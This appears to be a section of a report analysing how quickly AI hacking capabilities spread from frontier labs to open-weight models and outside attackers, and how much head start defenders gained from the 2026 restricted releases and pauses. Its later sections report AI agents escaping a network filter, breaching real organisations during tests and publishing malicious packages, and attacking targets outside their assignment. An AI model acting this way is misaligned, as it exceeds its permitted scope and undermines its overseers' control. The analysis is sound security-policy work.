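The largest open models need a rack of expensive hardware. An attacker who wants to avoid a hosting company may prefer a model small enough for a home computer. Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a Qwen model with about 31 billion parameters scored 53 on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, nearly eight months earlier.

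That estimate uses data up to August 2025, and Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. Small models look much weaker on the rebuilt index. Tom's Hardware reports that two leading ones, Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini, each scored 20 in November 2026, less than a third of Claude Fable 5.2's score. This gap suggests that a long attack run entirely from a home computer may be further off than the 2025 estimate implies, though it doesn't give a lag in months.

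### Falling prices

Cheaper models let more people use an ability that already exists and make more attempts each. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten every year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10–20 in a year and $1–4 in two. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks.

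AISI found a similar cost difference between models of about equal skill. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The difference was smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of these savings come from competition. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices again in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. A price cut that only reduces the seller's profit doesn't help an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware.

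Better algorithms also make training cheaper, though researchers disagree about how quickly. A group from Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If hardware prices stayed the same, an outsider with a thousandth of the first developer's budget would have to wait a little over four years to match its model's performance at the fastest rate in that range, and nearly 12 years at the slowest.

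Small developers may have to wait even longer. Another MIT group examined a claimed 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Using small-scale experiments and a survey of earlier work, the group could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remainder came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with computation, so people training small models gained much less. A criminal group would therefore be slow to develop these abilities by training from scratch, which is why published weights matter so much.

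### Distillation and theft

A developer can catch up faster by distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers to many questions, along with any reasoning it can see. Many people believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on this, though Tom's Hardware reports that several deny it. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and developers of closed models also hide much of their models' reasoning.

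Distillation can begin only once the copier has access to the better model, and the copy may not learn whatever that model refuses to do. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results at hacking, though this is only a guess and there may be other causes. A closed model that refuses to write attacks gives a copier few examples to learn from, so safeguards on closed models might lengthen the lag for hacking more than for general ability.

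Theft ends the lag at once and gives the thief the whole model, including abilities the developer has not released. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online within about two weeks. The measured lags leave out secret thefts, because a government that stole a model would have little reason to publish it.

### Computing power as a limit

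Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run thousands of agents. Kimi K3 is too large to run practically on local machines, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. Just holding them would require about 47 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

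Renting is easier. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would use 100 billion tokens and cost about $46,000, which many criminal groups could afford. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a single hosting company, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, so the thousand attempts would take up about 0.25% of one day's traffic.

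Computing power would limit a much larger campaign. A million attempts would cost $46 million and require as much processing as Fireworks does in two and a half days. A host might also notice the attacks and cut off the customer, although an attacker who rents bare machines and installs the model on them is harder to spot. Scarce hardware therefore does more to limit how many organisations a group can attack at once than to delay the first attacks.

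### Open weights in defenders' hands

Defenders use open models too. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. @IT reports that Hugging Face then defended itself with a GLM model, which had no such restrictions. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending code or patient records to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

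These benefits are real, but they don't give defenders a head start, because attackers can download the same model on the same day. To get a head start against outsiders, defenders need to have a comparable closed model earlier and be able to use it for security work.

Defenders with closed models also keep a better model after the open one arrives, an advantage Pilz and colleagues described. This works well for a software company that can send out a fix overnight, but it helps a hospital much less if the hospital hasn't installed fixes that already exist.

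### The outsider's date

The arrival date of an outsider's agent is

*A* = *F* + *L* + *b*,

where *F* is the date a leading developer releases the model, *L* is the diffusion lag, and *b* is the time the outsider needs to build an agent. If defenders can use the service from the release date, S equals *F* and their head start is *L* + *b*.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short hacking tasks in June. If we allow a generous month for building the agent, the outsider would have it in July. Defenders who started work when Opus 4.6 came out would finish a 3-month job in May 2026, a 12-month job in February 2027 and a 60-month job in February 2031.

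The table repeats the calculation for other lags, again allowing one month for building. Three months is roughly how long organisations take to patch most of their machines against a known flaw, and 60 months is an optimistic figure for moving most critical software to safer languages. Positive numbers are months to spare and negative numbers are months short.

| Diffusion lag | Head start | 3 months' hardening | 12 months' hardening | 60 months' hardening |
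|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months: Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 3 months | 0 | −9 | −57 |
| 4 months: Epoch AI's average for 2026 | 5 months | +2 | −7 | −55 |
| 7 months: AISI's upper figure for hacking | 8 months | +5 | −4 | −52 |
| 9 months: Tom's Hardware's upper estimate for Chinese models | 10 months | +7 | −2 | −50 |
| 12 months: Epoch AI's upper figure for one gaming card | 13 months | +10 | +1 | −47 |

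A 3-month job finishes in time in every row, though with no margin in the first. A 12-month job finishes in time only if attackers are limited to models that run on a single graphics card. A 60-month job would require a lag of nearly five years, and no estimate is close to that. Even if private tests are right and Epoch AI's estimate of the lag should be eight months instead of four, a 12-month job would still finish three months late.

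If the lag in the invented example were four months instead of 16, and building took one month instead of four, the criminal group would have its agent in June 2031 instead of September 2032. The defenders would then finish 13 months after the agent arrived.

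## What restricted releases and pauses in 2026 bought

Defenders can gain time beyond the open-weight lag if a developer gives them a model before the public can use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted a leading model in 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI also held back some of their own agents for a while. We can check how much time these choices gave defenders and what defenders did with it.

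### Who got Mythos Preview, and when

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Before the announcement, maintainers had fixed some of the flaws the model found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Early access is meant to let maintainers make such repairs before attackers have a comparable model.

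Hospitals and utilities mostly had to wait for access. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, sectors with few members in the first group. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. The new members therefore had at most seven days' lead over the public, and perhaps none, because each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

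The public version was less useful to criminals because Anthropic blocks dangerous requests. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in company tests of multi-stage attacks, the safeguards stopped a generally available model at the first prompt every time. But a week before the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic had said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

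Anthropic kept widening access for defenders. In August it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Customers received the results but not the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of direct access. Todd reports that regional hospitals can apply for the broadest tier, Defense Access, which blocked 46 of 50 attack trials. The next tier, for authorised penetration testers, blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks. So a regional hospital could apply for a Mythos model six months after Apple and Microsoft got one.

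### Astra and Argon

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra differently in September. It planned to offer the model to paying ChatGPT users within days of the first release, but trained or filtered the public version to refuse advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI said its Daybreak programme would widen access and loosen the safeguards for defenders. Since the public can already use the model, defenders keep their head start only as long as the public version refuses such requests.

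Google also limited access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). There is no known outside test of Argon's hacking ability, and no known count of repairs for either Daybreak or Argon comparable to Anthropic's. The evidence is therefore too limited to show what defenders gained.

The table gives the time from each restricted release to three later events, as far as they are known by early December.

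| Model and start date | Another developer matches its hacking | Public version | Open weights match its hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | About 1 month | 9 weeks, with safeguards | No match shown after 8 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | No match shown after 3 months | Days, with advanced hacking blocked | No match shown after 3 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Not known | Not known | Not known |

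Mythos Preview's one-month lead over other developers was measured on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on that test. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI, its main rival, already had one.

The lead may have been even smaller for finding flaws. Schneier on Security flatly denied that Mythos was better at this than other models. If that is right, attackers could already find many of the same flaws with other models, and the restriction mainly kept them from a better tool for exploiting flaws.

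The most encouraging result is the eight months without a matching open model, which is longer than AISI's usual lag of four to seven months. However, an untested model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have caught up.

### What defenders did with the time

Open-source maintainers fixed little before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic estimated on 22 May that it had reported 530 serious flaws to them and that they had patched 75 of these (14%). It had confirmed another 827 serious flaws but not yet reported them. Fable 5 was released to the public 18 days later.

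According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November, but only 13% had reached a maintainer. Maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the backlog of reported flaws at their average pace since May, even if Anthropic sent no more. That estimate somewhat overstates the work left, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers will decide that others don't need a fix.

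The number of fixed flaws is disputed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 in the ledger, against 629 on the dashboard. The ledger had gained 15 fixes while the dashboard gained 208. Garrity suspects that Anthropic doesn't check the ledger carefully enough. His employer, VulnCheck, sells help with prioritising flaws, but the mismatch is in Anthropic's own records. Even by the higher count, most reported flaws remain open.

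Some of those flaws are less urgent than they first seemed. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

Companies in the scheme repaired far more flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches released, based on data from 33 organisations. Fewer than half of the partners surveyed said how many flaws they had patched, so the true number is probably higher, and outsiders can't work out what share of the flaws has been patched.

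Anthropic's money may have gone to the wrong part of the job. At the launch, the company promised up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits paid for finding more flaws, but the shortage was of people to check and fix them. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security, which The Next Web says is also in credits.

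Few attackers seem to have used the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 in the public catalogue. Early fixes may explain part of this, but that autumn's AI-assisted attackers mostly used older flaws, which suggests they didn't need new ones.

### The secrecy of a found flaw

A restricted release protects defenders only until somebody else finds the same flaws. VulnCheck reports that the ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's own models may have produced some of these by finding the same flaw more than once, but Anthropic says that separate finders are increasingly discovering the same flaws.

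Anthropic has changed its disclosure rules as a result. From January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days, down from 90, to fix a newly reported serious flaw before disclosing it publicly, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Maintainers of software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, can agree on a longer timetable. For serious reports that had already passed the old deadline, maintainers get 30 more days.

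Anthropic will publish a flaw's full technical details 30 days after a patch exists, instead of 45. The median organisation in Verizon's study took 43 days to fix flaws under attack. At that pace, an organisation would have finished two days before publication under the old rule, but will finish 13 days after it under the new one. The shorter wait still makes sense if attackers would have worked out the flaw anyway, but it means Anthropic no longer expects secrecy to give defenders months.

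Anthropic also tried to get around its shortage of reviewers by launching OSS Scanner in October. The scanner sends findings to open-source maintainers who sign up, without human review. VulnCheck reports that curl's developers rejected 19 of the 34 reports they published, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess nine. Skipping the review speeds up reporting but gives volunteers more to check before they can repair anything.

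### What the pauses covered

Developers can also try to create a head start by pausing work on agents, but Anthropic weakened its commitment to pausing in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to stop development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. This makes sense in a race, since a developer without a lead can't delay the first dangerous agent by stopping alone. But the new rule requires no pause when rivals are close, as OpenAI was by May.

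OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work later in the year, after their agents had broken into outside systems. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, and Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

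| Developer | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | End date unclear |
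| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's customers got GPT-6.2 Astra two and a half to seven weeks after the planned October release. That model solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, so the delay held back a more capable hacking agent only briefly.

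Competitors carried on. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after announcing its own pause, and Google announced Argon five days after OpenAI's second pause became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. That month, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, which also gives no sign that the industry as a whole had slowed.

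The pauses look more useful if their purpose was to repair the laboratories' own controls. Two weeks is too short for the median organisation to install one urgent fix, but a laboratory can change its network filters in that time. But whatever OpenAI repaired in August did not stop its agent from getting past a filter on 20 September, 23 days after the company restarted its largest training run.

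### Agents inside the laboratory

Restricting who can use a model does little to protect anyone from the developer's own agents. Mythos 5 was one of three Anthropic models that broke into real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic was vetting outside users of its Mythos models during the same months.

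Astra shows a similar gap. The Next Web reported in September that the UK's AISI had tested it before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters on the public version can't prevent this if staff run the model without them.

In the invented example, the laboratory would have to hold back its own agent for 14 extra months while defenders finished their repairs. None of the 2026 delays with a known end lasted nearly that long. The best precedent is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. But OpenAI had to run the agent to learn that it wouldn't stay within its limits.
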